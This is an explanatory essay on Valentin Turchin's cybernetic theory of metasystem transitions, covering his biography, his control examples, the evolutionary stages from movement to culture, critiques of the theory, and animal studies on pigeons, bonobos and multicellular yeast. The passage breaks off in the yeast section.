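# Valentin Turchin's theory of metasystem transitions and the hierarchy of control

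## What is a metasystem transition, and how does it build a hierarchy of control?

A metasystem transition is the formation of a new level of control over systems that already exist. Valentin Turchin (1931–2010), a Soviet and later American physicist and computer scientist, coined the term and made it the central idea of *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), a history of evolution from the first moving cells to modern science. Turchin thought that in each large step of evolution, whatever used to control an organism, machine or society comes under the control of something newer. The theory belongs to cybernetics, the study of control and information in living things and machines.

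Turchin took a degree in theoretical physics at Moscow University in 1952 and spent about a decade at a physics institute in Obninsk before turning to computing. At the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow he created Refal, a programming language based on pattern matching. He was also a dissident. In 1968 he signed letters against the persecution of other dissidents and wrote *The Inertia of Fear*, an attack on what remained of Stalinism, which circulated underground. In 1973 he defended the physicist Andrei Sakharov against a press campaign. His institute demoted him and dismissed him the next year.

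Turchin had written *The Phenomenon of Science* by then, in 1970 according to *Biographical Notes on Valentin Turchin* on the website of Principia Cybernetica, a philosophical project he later helped to found. A leading Soviet publisher accepted the manuscript, and its reviewers praised it. Publication then stopped because of Turchin's politics, not the book's content, as the historian Loren Graham explained in the foreword to the American edition. Columbia University Press therefore published the book first, in New York in 1977, in Brand Frentz's English translation. The Soviet authorities expelled Turchin and his family the same year.

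### An animal that prefers 16 °C

In Turchin's theory, a system is an object considered as made of parts, called subsystems. Any object can be viewed this way, so Turchin noted in *The Initial Stages of Evolution*, the book's first chapter, that calling something a system is uninformative until we relate it to its subsystems. A system's state is its condition at a given moment. Cybernetics studies how a change of state in one subsystem causes a change of state in another, regardless of what the subsystems are made of. A radar circuit, a computer program and a nervous system can therefore have the same cybernetic description.

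For the remaining terms it helps to have an example. Turchin, in *Hierarchical Structures*, the second chapter, imagines a sea animal with a flexible shell that does best in water at about 16 °C. It has four nerve cells that matter here:

- R, a receptor, responds to the temperature of the water.
- A, a classifier, takes its input from R and fires at a rate that depends on the temperature.
- Z, the "goal fixer," has no connection to the outside and fires steadily at the rate A would have at 16 °C.
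- E, an effector, responds to the difference between A and Z by expanding or contracting the shell.

Suppose the water is at 12 °C. A and Z fire at different rates, E changes the animal's volume, and the animal rises toward the warmer surface. As it rises, A's rate approaches Z's, and at 16 °C the two rates are equal. In water at 20 °C the difference has the opposite sign and the animal sinks.

The firing of A is a representation, which is a state inside the animal that stands for a state of something else, here the warmth of the water. The firing of Z also represents a temperature, the one the animal seeks as its goal, which may be far from the current temperature. The arrangement contains feedback because each movement changes what the animal senses, which in turn changes the next movement.

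Turchin counted everything outside the nervous system as environment, including the animal's own body. In this sense the animal controls part of its environment, even though it doesn't heat or cool the sea. By controlling the shell's volume, the loop controls the animal's depth, and so the temperature the animal meets.

Turchin invented this wiring and had no fossil or anatomical evidence for it. He wanted only to show that copying and selection could produce a goal. If growth duplicates a classifier but not its link to the receptor, the copy is left "hanging in the air." Such a cell receives no signals from outside and can hold a fixed value for comparison.

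Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control*, which Turchin wrote with three colleagues in 1996, generalizes the example. A controller can change the controlled system in any way, and can even destroy it. The controlled system can affect the controller only by changing the controller's representation of it. Control is therefore asymmetric, even though each system affects the other.

### From A1, A2, A3 to a metasystem

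Turchin originally defined a metasystem transition as a sequence of events in an organism. His third chapter, *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, starts with the "highest controlling device," the subsystem that arose most recently and has the highest level of organization. Replication turns this device into several similar ones, A1, A2, A3 and so on, which become parts of a single whole. Through trial and error, meaning variation followed by selection, a new subsystem X forms and controls them. X and the devices it controls make up the metasystem. X is now the highest controlling device and can go through the same process.

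The steps overlap. X begins to form while its subsystems are still few, and they multiply in large numbers only afterward. Turchin called this the law of branching growth. The subsystems also change inside the metasystem. A free-living cell has to do everything for itself. In an animal, other cells take over most of those jobs, so the cell can become a muscle or nerve cell, but it loses its independence.

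Turchin also described the transition by what the system does. An activity that used to be the highest one comes under the control of a new activity. In his later notation this is the functional formula:

**control of A = A′**

In Turchin's formula "control of A = A′", A is the old top activity and A′ is the new one. The equals sign means that the new activity consists in controlling the old one. The earliest case he identified in animals is "control of position = movement." Before cells had organs of motion, the position of their parts in space was a matter of chance. Cilia and flagella allowed cells to control it. Movement then became something to control, and Turchin followed the series up to human thinking and culture.

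Turchin described activities rather than parts because, as he freely admitted, he did not know how brains carry them out. When an animal carries out a plan with several subgoals, such as a cat that crouches in order to jump onto a chair, its nervous system might use one comparison unit whose goal keeps changing, or many units that take turns. Both would produce the same crouch and the same jump. In the 1970s nobody could say which kind of wiring had evolved, but the functional formula applies to both.

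The formula has a limitation, which Turchin recognized at least in part. Strictly speaking, an activity such as barking is a set of states of the dog, and nobody can specify that set without knowing the dog's internal structure. Without that knowledge, A and A′ are names for behavior seen from outside, and the formula does not show whether A′ controls A or merely appeared later and made use of it.

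### How the levels fit together

Repeated transitions build a hierarchy of control, which Turchin described most fully in *A Dialogue on Metasystem Transition* (1995). The first-level controller forms a representation of the environment, compares it with a goal, and acts. The second-level controller forms a representation of the first-level controller's representation and influences how that controller acts. Representations become more abstract as they pass up the hierarchy. Goals pass down from the most general one at the top, which for an animal is survival and reproduction.

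A new level adds a feedback loop and keeps the old ones. The first level stays in direct contact with the environment, and the second affects the environment only through the first. Turchin compared this to a computer program that calls a subprogram. The second level sets a goal, the first level works until it reaches that goal, and control returns to the second level, which can set another.

Turchin gave his sea animal just one level. The following example of a second level is not in his text. Suppose that the animal's prey lives deeper, at 12 °C, and that the animal has another nerve cell, N, with inputs from A and the gut. N's state depends on whether the animal has fed recently at its present temperature. If it has gone hungry at 16 °C for some hours, N shifts Z to the rate that A would have at 12 °C.

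Nothing else needs to change. E responds to the new difference between A and Z, and the animal sinks until the difference disappears. If a current lifts it into water at 14 °C, the old loop brings it back down without N's help. Once the gut is full, N returns Z to its earlier rate and the animal rises again. N has no connection to the shell and affects the animal's depth only by changing the temperature that the lower loop maintains. The functional formula for this step might be "control of temperature-keeping = foraging."

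In the simplest case, one controller governs one loop. In Turchin's fuller picture, each controller has many similar units beneath it, which make up the penultimate level. He added that the hierarchies evolution produces are much less regular than the diagram, since a transition can occur in one subsystem but not in its neighbors.

### Scope, scale and some examples

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, which Turchin wrote with his former student Cliff Joslyn in 1993, calls the original system the *scope* of the transition and the number of systems integrated its *scale*. When a state forms an army from conscripts, the scope is the individual conscript and the scale is the number of conscripts. The society in which the army arises is not the scope, because the transition doesn't join societies. In the *Dialogue*, the scale is two for the atoms in a hydrogen molecule and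 astronomically large for a crystal.

Computing offers a different kind of example. In a mechanical calculator, the highest activity is executing the four arithmetic operations. John von Neumann's idea was to store a program in the machine and treat it as data. The program then controlled which operations the hardware executed, adding a second level. Fortran, an early programming language that did not depend on a particular machine, added a third level, a translator that turns what the programmer writes into the machine's program. Turchin and Joslyn do not count the human user because the user stands above all these levels.

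The Fortran step is control only in a loose sense. The translator finishes its work before the program runs and gets no information about how the program performs, so it has no feedback loop like the one that keeps the sea animal at 16 °C. The example qualifies because Turchin and Joslyn let a controller govern the *production* of its subsystems as well as their behavior.

### How the definition changed

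The 1977 definition of a metasystem required many similar subsystems. By the 1990s Turchin and Joslyn had set the minimum scale at one, so a new control level was enough even if nothing multiplied. The sea animal with its extra cell N has a single temperature loop, so it is not a metasystem under the 1977 definition, but under the later one adding N is a metasystem transition of scale one.

The relaxed definition covers more cases, including the stored-program computer, which no longer has to be shown to contain many calculators. It also has some support in the 1977 text, where a controller starts to form while its subsystems are few, since one is the smallest possible few. But the old definition's requirement of copying tied the transition to ordinary Darwinian evolution, in which organisms reproduce their parts and selection sorts the arrangements. It also excluded trivial cases, such as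 fitting a timer to a lamp, which the relaxed definition counts as a metasystem transition with a scale of one.

In *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, Sharov (1998) also loosened the requirement that the parts be alike. Sharov kept Turchin's two steps, duplication and then control over the copies, as the "homogeneous" type of transition, and added a "heterogeneous" type, symbiosis, in which dissimilar and initially independent components join together. The addition is sensible for biology, but symbiosis is a different process because it doesn't begin with replication.

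Turchin's treatment of multicellular organisms changed even more. In 1977 he agreed that cells joining into an animal was a transition from system to metasystem, but said it concerned structure "exclusively" and had no functional description. Single cells could already respond to a stimulus, and he considered it a technical question whether evolution increased that ability by multiplying parts within a cell or by joining whole cells. Turchin and Joslyn later called the same event the "classic example" of a metasystem transition.

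Multicellularity is an excellent teaching example because the copies are visible and everyone knows what they turned into. It fits the later definition less well, since that definition requires an additional mechanism that controls the subsystems. Turchin and Joslyn say that control at first amounted to "just holding cells together," through the laws of nature and with no separate controlling part. They also leave multicellularity out of their list of the functional formulas that lead from movement to culture. As a compromise, the *Dialogue* treats the joining of cells as a structural transition that makes the next functional one possible. The theory then has two kinds of transition, and a claim about one may not hold for the other.

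These changes rest on a broader idea of control. In the first chapter of the 1977 book, control meant organization in time that serves a purpose. In the *Dialogue*, Turchin wanted the word to cover duplication, variation and exploration as well, partly so that the invention of formal logic, which turned mathematical proof into an object of mathematics, would count as a metasystem transition. Turchin and his colleagues conceded in 1996 that their definition was "pretty wide" and that in limiting cases perception or action could be missing. Even a hydrogen molecule counts as control, with its electron shell controlling the two protons. The concept has become so general that it is difficult to say which lasting interaction between two things would not be control.

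### Graham and Joslyn on the clarity of the idea

Graham anticipated doubts of this kind in his foreword to the book. He wrote that everything depended on two terms, "representation" and "metasystem transition", and predicted that critics would ask whether the book made either clear.

The first term, "representation," had already caused trouble in translation. Turchin's Russian word, *predstavlenie*, can also mean an idea or a mental image. Turchin at first preferred "notion," but it sounded strange to credit an amoeba with notions. The translator finally chose "representation," which suits the amoeba but seems too limited for human thought. Graham didn't think a better word would have solved the problem. Turchin was using one term across stages at which, by his own account, qualitatively new properties appeared, and this raised the old question of whether mental life reduces to simpler processes.

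Turchin's usage supports Graham. In the second chapter he uses "representation" only for the states of cells that have lost their link to the senses, so Z has one and A does not. In the third chapter the word covers the state of any subsystem of the brain, so it applies to both cells. By the 1990s he uses it mainly for the controller's record of what it controls, which is A's function. The sea animal works the same way under all three senses, but a reader who moves between the texts has to check each time which sense Turchin is using.

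Graham traced the difficulty with the term "metasystem transition" to Hegel. Turchin held that classical logic describes attributes but not relations, and that one needs Hegel's dialectic to see how a whole exceeds the sum of its parts. This criticism is fair of Aristotle's logic, but modern predicate logic handles relations, so the definition of a metasystem does not need Hegel's dialectic.

Joslyn (1986), in *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin*, was more favorable. Joslyn called the concept "simple and central to all systems science" and thought it had seldom been stated so clearly, but found Turchin's treatment lacking in rigor. Turchin had written for general readers, introduced the concept of information only in passing and left out entropy, the standard measure of how many states remain open to a system. Joslyn thought entropy could make precise the sense in which a transition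 frees something previously fixed, and proposed a short formalization in terms of sets.

Joslyn also objected to sentences such as "Nature's next task is to control movement." They obscure what cybernetics has to explain, which is how purposeful behavior can come out of a process without a purpose. Joslyn hoped that they came from translation and a popular style, not from a belief in some special force behind life. The skeptical friend in the *Dialogue* makes the same objection nine years later. Turchin answers that all such phrases can be translated into the language of trial and error, and then admits that "sometimes I think that there is more behind that metaphor."

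## How does control of control lead from movement to human thought?

Turchin uses a series of formulas to trace evolution from cells that drift to people who plan. The activity on the right of each formula is the one being controlled in the next. His first stage is the chemical foundations of life, for which he gave no formula, so movement is stage two and human thinking is stage six. The *Dialogue*, from about two decades later, names most of the stages after animals and changes some of the formulas.

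| Stage | Formula in 1977 | Formula in the *Dialogue* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical foundations | none | none |
| 2. Movement | control of position = movement | none |
| 3. Irritability | control of movement = irritability | control of actions = cell irritation (hydra) |
| 4. Complex reflex | control of irritability = complex reflex | control of cell irritation = reflex (ant) |
| 5. Associating | control of reflexes = associating | control of reflexes = association (dog) |
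| 6. Thinking | control of associating = thinking | control of association = thinking (human) |
| 7. Culture | control of thinking = culture | control of thinking = culture |

### From drifting to reflexes

Turchin described a metasystem transition as a step in which something once determined by outside conditions becomes variable and can be shaped by trial and error. In the first step, the position of a cell's parts became variable. The cell could then travel, but it moved in the same way whatever was around it.

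Irritability makes movement depend on the surroundings, so the animal can react to them. An outside influence changes the state of one region of the cell, and the change spreads to the regions that produce motion. The *Dialogue*'s example is the hydra, a tiny water animal with two layers of cells, which squeezes itself into a ball when someone pricks it with a needle.

In an animal like this, the link between stimulus and response is direct and always the same. A nerve net puts other cells between them, so the response also depends on the animal's internal state, including its goal. Turchin called this a complex reflex. The sea animal with the flexible shell belongs at this stage, since whether it rises or sinks depends partly on its goal. The *Dialogue*'s ant has far more elaborate programs, but all of them are present at birth and experience can't change them.

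Turchin suspected that nerve nets developed through a whole series of metasystem transitions, which he combined into one formula for convenience, so the number of stages is partly his choice. The *Dialogue* also drops the separate formula for movement, which leaves it without an explanation of where actions come from. It starts from primitive plants, which it says perform no actions of their own, and then describes the hydra's nerve cells taking control of actions. The 1977 series avoids this gap because movement exists before anything controls it.

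### Pavlov's whistle

The wiring is fixed at the fourth stage and becomes variable at the fifth. Turchin's example was Ivan Pavlov's experiment on the conditioned reflex. Food makes a dog salivate. If a whistle always accompanies the food, the two become linked in a single representation, which Turchin labeled U. U leads to salivation because food is part of it. Later the whistle alone produces U, and the dog salivates without food.

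The link between whistle and food is an association. *Associating* is the process that makes such links and lets them disappear. An animal can have associations without any associating. People, for example, see a curved line in a row of dots because of inborn links that no training will remove. Turchin admitted that "associating" was an awkward word, but his theory depends on it. In 1977 he defined associating, which a dog can do, as "control of associations," but in the *Dialogue* the same phrase means human thinking.

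Learning also gives the animal models. For Turchin, a model is a system whose states correspond to those of another system and change in a corresponding way. He gave the example of a siege in which a candle burns down toward a trail of gunpowder under a fortress wall, while an identical candle, lit at the same moment, burns in the commander's tent. The commander can't see the candle under the wall, but knows from the one in the tent how much time remains. A model that runs faster than what it represents can also predict it. A dog that catches a lump of sugar in the air must have such a model in its brain. Turchin's fifth-stage animals therefore already have knowledge and foresight, and he reserved something narrower than either for humans.

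### Finding a path from A to Z

A dog associates things that occur together in its experience, but Turchin thought humans could associate any two things at will, such as an elder tree in the garden and an uncle in Kiev. Most of these combinations are useless, but a few are valuable, and experience would never have supplied them. Someone who needs to drive in a nail and has no hammer may notice a bronze bust of Napoleon on the table. Nothing in the person's experience connects the bust with nails, but the person compares the two, pictures the blow and picks up the bust. This is what Turchin meant by "control of associating = thinking," or, less exactly, by imagination.

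He gave a small model of how it works. Call the present situation A and the desired one Z. The brain knows which situations lead directly to which others, and what action each move requires:

- From A it is possible to reach B, C or D.
- From B the moves lead to E or F.
- From D they lead to G, H, I or J.
- From H they lead back to B or C.
- From I they lead to B, C or the goal, Z.

Z is not among the situations that A leads to. An animal that can only use the list as it stands will do nothing or try moves in no particular order. If it chose at random among the available moves, it would have one chance in 36 of going straight to Z.

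A human being tries the moves mentally. B leads to E and F, but the list has no moves from either, and it has none from C. D leads to G, H, I and J. The list has no moves from G or J, and H leads back to B and C, but I leads to Z. The person has found a new sequence, A → D → I → Z, and can carry it out. Working backward is quicker here, because Z appears only after I, I only after D, and D after A.

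Every step in the new line was already on the list, so the line adds no fact about the world, but the list itself has become something to work on. The skeptic in the *Dialogue* objects that dogs already combine associations, and asks what is new. Turchin replies that a dog's combinations arise spontaneously and are tested in real behavior, where the animal's survival is at stake. In humans the whole cycle of trial and error runs inside the brain, where it is many times faster and a mistake that would be fatal in real behavior does no harm.

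### The bench and the fence

Turchin's main example of an animal without imagination is a dog that wants to get over a fence. The dog knows how to drag a bench, and if someone puts the bench next to the fence, it will climb up and jump over. But Turchin claimed that a dog won't drag the bench there unless someone has taught it the whole sequence. Dragging the bench brings no reward, and the dog can't jump over while the bench is somewhere else. The dog can foresee what a bench at the fence would allow, but can't make putting one there its goal.

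He cited no experiment on dogs, but a famous one on pigeons comes close. Robert Epstein and colleagues carried it out in 1984, as Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman*. Epstein's team taught pigeons to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana above it. In separate sessions, with no banana present, the birds learned to push a movable box toward a green spot on the wall. Then the experimenters hung the banana out of reach and supplied a movable box but no spot. At first the pigeons kept glancing from one object to the other. It took them no more than about two minutes to push the box beneath the toy, stop there, climb up and peck.

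So pigeons can join two actions that they learned separately, which Turchin said a dog can't do. It's unclear whether they imagined the result. Epstein thought that they had transferred the role of the green spot to the banana, and that each action then produced the situation that triggered the next. In a later experiment by another researcher, two pigeons learned to push the box *away* from the spot. In the test with the banana, one pushed the box away from the banana and the other didn't push at all. Two birds are a very small sample, but the result supports Epstein's reading, because a pigeon that pictured the box under the banana would have had a reason to push it there.

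Rodrigues and colleagues rebuilt the task as a touchscreen game to record every move. Pigeons learned to steer a Pacman figure around barriers to a banana and, in a different setting, to send it through portals to a green dot. New puzzles then required both skills. Only three of the eight pigeons completed the training, and some of those three showed signs of combining the skills. The bench and the fence are a poor test of imagination because an animal, and presumably a person, can pass through fifth-stage learning alone.

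### Bonobos with sticks

Tool-making and planning are better tests, because the animal has to prepare for a situation it is not yet in. *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use* (Zanutto, Funkhouser and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 48 bonobos in two groups at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The researchers placed a large log in each group's forest enclosure, with food in holes that the bonobos could reach with a stick. Nobody had seen these bonobos use sticks to extract food before. The researchers filmed the first three hours of each session, on nine days for one group and eight for the other. In the first period, the bonobos had to find their own tools. In the second, the researchers left sticks near the log and later put them in the holes.

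Thirty-four bonobos used tools, and 30 made or modified them. Twenty-eight arrived at the log carrying a tool or suitable material at least once, 94 times in all, which the researchers interpret as planning. Before anyone provided sticks, 11 members of one group had learned to get the food out, compared with two in the other.

Some of the 94 cases may have a simpler explanation. The bonobos at this sanctuary drag branches around anyway, and the first individual in each group to arrive with suitable material didn't make a tool from it. But bonobos arrived with such material more often as the experiment went on, as one would expect if they were preparing for the log. In 1977, Turchin mentioned similar behavior in apes that stacked cubes to reach food and split a stick that was too thick to fit into a pipe, but he still drew the line between apes and humans.

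Turchin tended to treat the absence of a behavior as evidence that a mechanism was missing, an inference that would have failed with bonobos. Wild bonobos rarely use tools, and as a population they don't use them to extract food. Someone who had watched only wild bonobos might have concluded that they lacked the necessary kind of brain. The sanctuary bonobos in the study belong to the same species, but they had opportunity, company and, in many cases, a human upbringing.

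In the *Dialogue*, Turchin anticipates counterexamples from animal behavior. When the skeptic begins to tell a story about a clever dog, Turchin interrupts to say that they are discussing "two types of brain and behavior," not the abilities of particular animals. The dog in his own example is schematic. He calls a chimpanzee that prepares a stick to get a banana out of a tube "a border case," and says that if someone shows him a chimpanzee that can make a stone ax, he will call it a primitive man.

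Idealized types are legitimate in a theory this general, but the remark about the ax goes too far, because it makes the boundary hold by definition. Later evidence also counts against it. Zanutto and colleagues mention Kanzi, a language-trained bonobo that knapped stone tools, used symbols to ask for tools and carried them to where it would need them later. Knapping stone is simpler than making an ax, but few people would call Kanzi a primitive man.

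Turchin's 1977 version of the claim is better. He granted that apes and other higher animals have the rudiments of imagination, and he saw them in play. A kitten that chases paper on a string has bitten the paper often enough to know that it isn't food, yet it carries out part of its plan for hunting. At some point, he wrote, our ancestors' control of associating crossed a threshold and became important for survival. This version is compatible with the evidence from bonobos. It also fits his rule that a controller starts to form before its subsystems multiply, and he took the large human cortex as a sign of that multiplication. But it also means that the sixth stage no longer begins with humans. If a kitten has a little of the new control, humans differ from other animals in how much of it they have and what they have done with it.

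### Names and fingers

Turchin thought language made humans a turning point. Greater individual intelligence would not have been enough, because it would have been only one more step in a progression from jellyfish to frog to dog to ape. He derived language from control of associating. The word "lion" has nothing in common with a lion, so a person has to connect the two deliberately. Animals also communicate, but he regarded their signals as part of instinct and thought they changed only as the species evolved.

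In Turchin's account, people first used language to communicate and then found that they could build models with it. He imagined a scout called Uu, who watches enemies go in and out of a cave. Uu bends a finger for each man who enters and straightens one for each who leaves. The bent fingers show how many men are inside, even though Uu can't see the men, just as the commander's candle showed the time left before the explosion. Uu doesn't need fingers if three men enter and two leave, because the brain recognizes such small numbers directly. But if 25 enter and 13 or 14 leave, the brain has no model for this, and Uu will need pebbles or number words.

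Uu would have reason to count even with nobody to report to. Turchin therefore regarded language as a continuation of the brain in outside material. An astronomer calculating where a planet will be next month is doing essentially what Uu did. Language also gives people names, which allow them to think about themselves.

### Society as a "super-being"

Since language connects everyone who speaks it, the models belong to the whole society and outlast the people who made them. Turchin called this the seventh stage of evolution and gave it the formula "control of thinking = culture." Society could be seen as a single super-being, with all the people and their clothes, houses, machines and books as its body and language as its nervous system. Ants also form societies, and Turchin was willing to call an anthill an organism, but he considered it an evolutionary dead end because ants exchange only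 signals about basic needs and build no new models together. Human society evolves far faster because ideas compete in people's heads rather than through generations of natural selection.

In the steps from movement to thinking, each new controller is part of a single animal. The next controller, culture, is spread over millions of people, and it's hard to identify the part that does the controlling. The skeptic in the *Dialogue* complains that Turchin's notion of culture covers nearly everything. Turchin concedes this "to some extent" and says he doesn't know how to separate out the part of culture that controls thinking. He says that even the way a child learns to lace boots controls the child's later thinking about boots.

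Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist who worked with Turchin on Principia Cybernetica, objected more precisely that joining people into a society produced only a *supersystem*, a larger whole without a new level of control. Turchin quotes him as saying that society adds "merely additional constraints on the exchange of thoughts." Society might, for instance, determine who talks to whom and in what language without governing how anyone develops a new way of thinking.

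Turchin answers that society does govern thinking, by turning the thoughts of individuals into systems of thinking and implanting these in the next generation. One person alone could not create our culture in a million years, just as a single nerve cell can't build a model of the world. He agrees that integration alone is not enough, as ants show, but thinks that integration and the new level of control develop together.

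His answer deals with part of the objection, since schools and sciences shape how people think as well as what they pass on to each other. But he doesn't point to a controller that has a representation of what it controls, which his own scheme normally requires. In *Scientific Publications Francis Heylighen*, an annotated list of his own work, Heylighen defines control as a constraint exerted by a *separate* system, and culture seems to lack such a system. A 1995 paper on the same list, written with the psychologist Donald Campbell, takes a middle position. It describes human society as a "weakly integrated social metasystem" because people who cooperate also keep competing with one another. That description fits the facts better than "super-being" does.

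Turchin warned in 1977 that the comparison of society with an organism, in a vulgarized form, could easily lead to the idea of a fascist-type totalitarian state. He added that the possibility of vulgarizing a theory is no argument against its truth.

Turchin was shocked when several reviewers of *The Inertia of Fear* called his views incompatible with pluralistic democracy, although much of the book attacks Soviet totalitarianism and the KGB had confiscated half the manuscript. In the *Dialogue* he replies that control limits freedom without necessarily abolishing it, and that a free society has at least as many hierarchies as a totalitarian one, but they work through markets and laws rather than the direct orders of the Soviet system. He also insists that a super-being must preserve the creative freedom of its members, just as cells in an animal go on metabolizing and dividing. The analogy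 is less reassuring than he intended, because by his own account of specialization, a cell that joins an animal loses the ability to live in any other way.

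## Why do the parts multiply after a controller appears?

Turchin's formulas show which activity each new controller controls, but they don't explain why animals came to have so many receptors, nerve cells and muscle cells. Turchin explained this increase with his law of branching growth of the penultimate level.

The process starts with a few similar subsystems, which become linked to a rudimentary controller through trial and error. The controller makes further copies of the subsystems useful, so selection favors organisms that have more of them. As the number of subsystems rises, both they and the controller improve. In Turchin's words, the controller "precedes and causes" this increase.

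A transition therefore becomes visible only some time after it begins. A controller with three or four parts beneath it changes an animal's behavior very little, and by the time the change is obvious, the parts below it have already multiplied. Turchin described a similar delay in technology in the book's fifth chapter, *From Step to Step*. Tanners and potters were making new materials before anyone smelted metal, but the advantage of producing materials became indisputable only with metal, especially iron.

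Principia Cybernetica Web's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level*, which Turchin wrote with Heylighen and Joslyn, adds that the growth eventually slows. Adding subsystems makes better control more valuable, and better control makes it more useful to add subsystems, so change speeds up until the system approaches a new equilibrium.

### Two light receptors and a nerve cell

Turchin's best example is the growth of vision. An animal with one light receptor can detect how bright its surroundings are, but not where the light comes from. Turchin imagined an animal with two receptors on different sides of its body. The difference between their signals shows which side is brighter, and a single nerve cell can turn that difference into movement toward or away from the light. So few parts can be connected in only a few ways, so random variation can produce a useful connection.

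Suppose instead that a mutation gives the animal 20 receptors but nothing to combine their signals. Most of them use energy without helping the animal, so selection tends to remove them. Once a nerve cell compares the receptors' signals, extra receptors are worth having. Growth can copy the whole group of two receptors and their nerve cell, or only the receptors, so that one nerve cell adds up the light from a larger area. A few of these units can then become the parts for another round of trial and error. The next level of cells might respond to a spot, the edge of a shadow or the movement of that edge.

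In the *Dialogue*, Turchin stressed that the new level has to compress what the receptors supply. His second chapter shows how much compression is possible, using an imaginary device that recognizes drawings of houses. A screen of 1,000 by 1,000 receptors supplies a million bits. Above it, 400 units each report the end points of one line in 40 bits, for a total of 16,000 bits. The next level recognizes triangles, rectangles and other parallelograms, which reduces the total to 5,830 bits. At the top, one unit reports whether the drawing shows a house. Without the levels above them, most of the million receptors would be useless.

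Turchin saw the same pattern at other scales. DNA is built from four kinds of nucleotide, and once their sequences encoded the forms of proteins, the chains grew to many thousands of nucleotides. Animals grew from small groups of cells to their present sizes after cells became able to cooperate.

Turchin also applied the law to the human brain. In this case, the new controller is whatever lets people associate things at will, and the penultimate level consists of the physical devices that form associations. More of these devices mean a larger memory. Turchin therefore thought the law explained why the human cerebral cortex has a larger area than that of a horse or an orangutan.

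The cortex is weaker evidence than the light receptors because Turchin could date the new controller only by what our ancestors made. In his figures, skull capacity rises from 800–900 cubic centimeters in *Pithecanthropus*, an early human now classed as *Homo erectus*, to 1,200–1,700 in modern people, while stone tools improve over the same period. This fits the idea that the controller and its subsystems develop together, but it doesn't show which came first.

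### 120 arrangements or 10¹⁵⁷

The *Dialogue* gives three general factors that affect how many parts evolution can join. Two of them favor large numbers. The energy that binds a structure together grows with its volume, while outside disturbances act on its surface. If a cube becomes ten times as wide, its volume grows 1,000-fold and its surface only 100-fold, so it has ten times as much binding energy per unit of surface. Having more systems also means more trials, which raises the chance that one will produce something useful.

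The remaining factor, the number of possible arrangements, works in the opposite direction. A row of *n* different units can be ordered in *n*! ways, where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For five units, 5! = 120, and trial and error can easily test them all. For 100 units, 100! is about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷. (The web version of the *Dialogue* prints a much smaller figure, apparently 10⁵⁶.) Even if a billion billion of these orders were useful, random trials would find one about once in 10¹⁴⁰ tries.

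The numbers are larger still for nerve nets. Turchin compared two ways of connecting *n* receptors to *n* effectors. If they form separate pairs, and each connection can either pass on a signal or reverse it, there are 2ⁿ possible nets. If every effector can depend in any way on all the receptors, there are 2 to the power of (*n* × 2ⁿ). With two receptors and two effectors, the first arrangement allows 4 nets and the second allows 256. With 100 of each, the second allows roughly 10 to the power of 10³².

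Evolution can avoid this explosion by finding small useful units and then combining them. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Trial-and-error in a Metasystem Transition*, written by Turchin in 1999, uses blocks of five. The method can be applied to the 100 units above:

- Arranging the units in 20 blocks of five takes at most 20 × 120 = 2,400 trials.
- Arranging those 20 blocks in four larger blocks takes at most 4 × 120 = 480.
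- Arranging the four larger blocks takes at most 4! = 24.

The total is 2,904 trials instead of 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷. This reduction requires each small block to be stable enough to last until it meets others, and the final arrangement to be one that such blocks can form. If an arrangement brings no benefit until all 100 units are in place, this method won't find it.

The calculation explains why the first combination is small. It also explains why growth can then be fast, because adding another copy to a pattern that already works requires no new search. Turchin went further and called the metasystem transition "just a fact of combinatorics," but the arithmetic only shows that complex things have to be built in stages. It doesn't show that each stage needs a controller, since ordinary chemical bonds can hold a block together.

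### Tools that make tools

A transition can also make further transitions possible. Turchin called this the stairway effect and compared it to a small child at the bottom of a giant stone stairway. For years the child can't climb at all. Once the child is tall enough to climb one step, the child can therefore climb the rest.

His main example is tools. A person makes a tool, B, to work on objects of some kind, A. Later the person makes another tool, C, to produce better versions of B, and then D to improve C. A might be wood, B a stone blade that cuts it, and C a hammerstone that strikes blades from a larger stone. At each step, the previous tool becomes the object of work. Once people grasp this principle, they can apply it as often as they like.

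A subsystem goes through a series of metasystem transitions within a larger system, which Turchin called the *ultrametasystem*. This larger system must persist while the subsystem changes, and provide the conditions for the next step. For tools, it is the whole system of production, including the people who do the physical and mental work. It is not an extra controller at the top of the hierarchy.

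Turchin traced this series from stone axes to computers. Engines took over the movement of a machine's working parts, and automatic devices then began to control the engines. These steps fit his definition well, but the spear with a stone point fits it badly. Turchin counted the spear as a metasystem transition because its maker joins two things that used to be separate, yet neither the shaft nor the point controls the other. The stairway effect concerns the number of levels, so it is a separate claim from the law of branching growth, which concerns the number of parts on one level.

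### What would contradict the law

The law would be wrong if parts multiplied in large numbers within a whole before any controller for them began to form. Turchin's first chapter describes such a case in the hydra, whose receptors connect directly to its muscles. As the hydra grows, these simple reflexes multiply, and many of them working side by side let a tentacle wrap around prey. In his account, the nerve cells that coordinate receptors and muscles appear only after the animal has "a large number of receptors and effectors."

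The parts can multiply first here because each reflex is useful on its own. An extra leaf can likewise catch light without coordinating with the others. Turchin's premise that extra parts are useless without coordination is true of receptors in an eye but not of parts in general. Receptors did become far more numerous once nerve nets existed, but that shows only that a controller allows *more* growth, which is a weaker claim than Turchin's.

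A controller that appears without later growth in the number of parts doesn't count against the law either. In 1999 Turchin wrote that the controlling factor may keep the number of parts fixed or may let it rise without limit, and that only the second kind leads to branching growth. A hydrogen molecule stays at two atoms, while a crystal can keep adding them. To test the law, a researcher would have to know in advance which kind of controller is present.

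One would also have to identify the controller without using the growth as evidence, because if whatever allows parts to accumulate counts as their controller, the law is true by definition. In a nervous system this is possible in principle. A biologist can find the cell that receives signals from the receptors, disable it and see whether the animal still turns toward the light. In a cluster of cells it is much harder, especially since Turchin and Joslyn counted merely holding the cells together as control.

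### Yeast clusters with 450,000 cells

Biologists can now watch cells form large groups in the laboratory. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that began in 2018 with baker's yeast, which usually lives as single cells. The researchers deleted the gene *ACE2*. Without it, each new cell stays attached to its mother, and the cells form a branching cluster known as snowflake yeast. Clusters reproduce when pieces break off.

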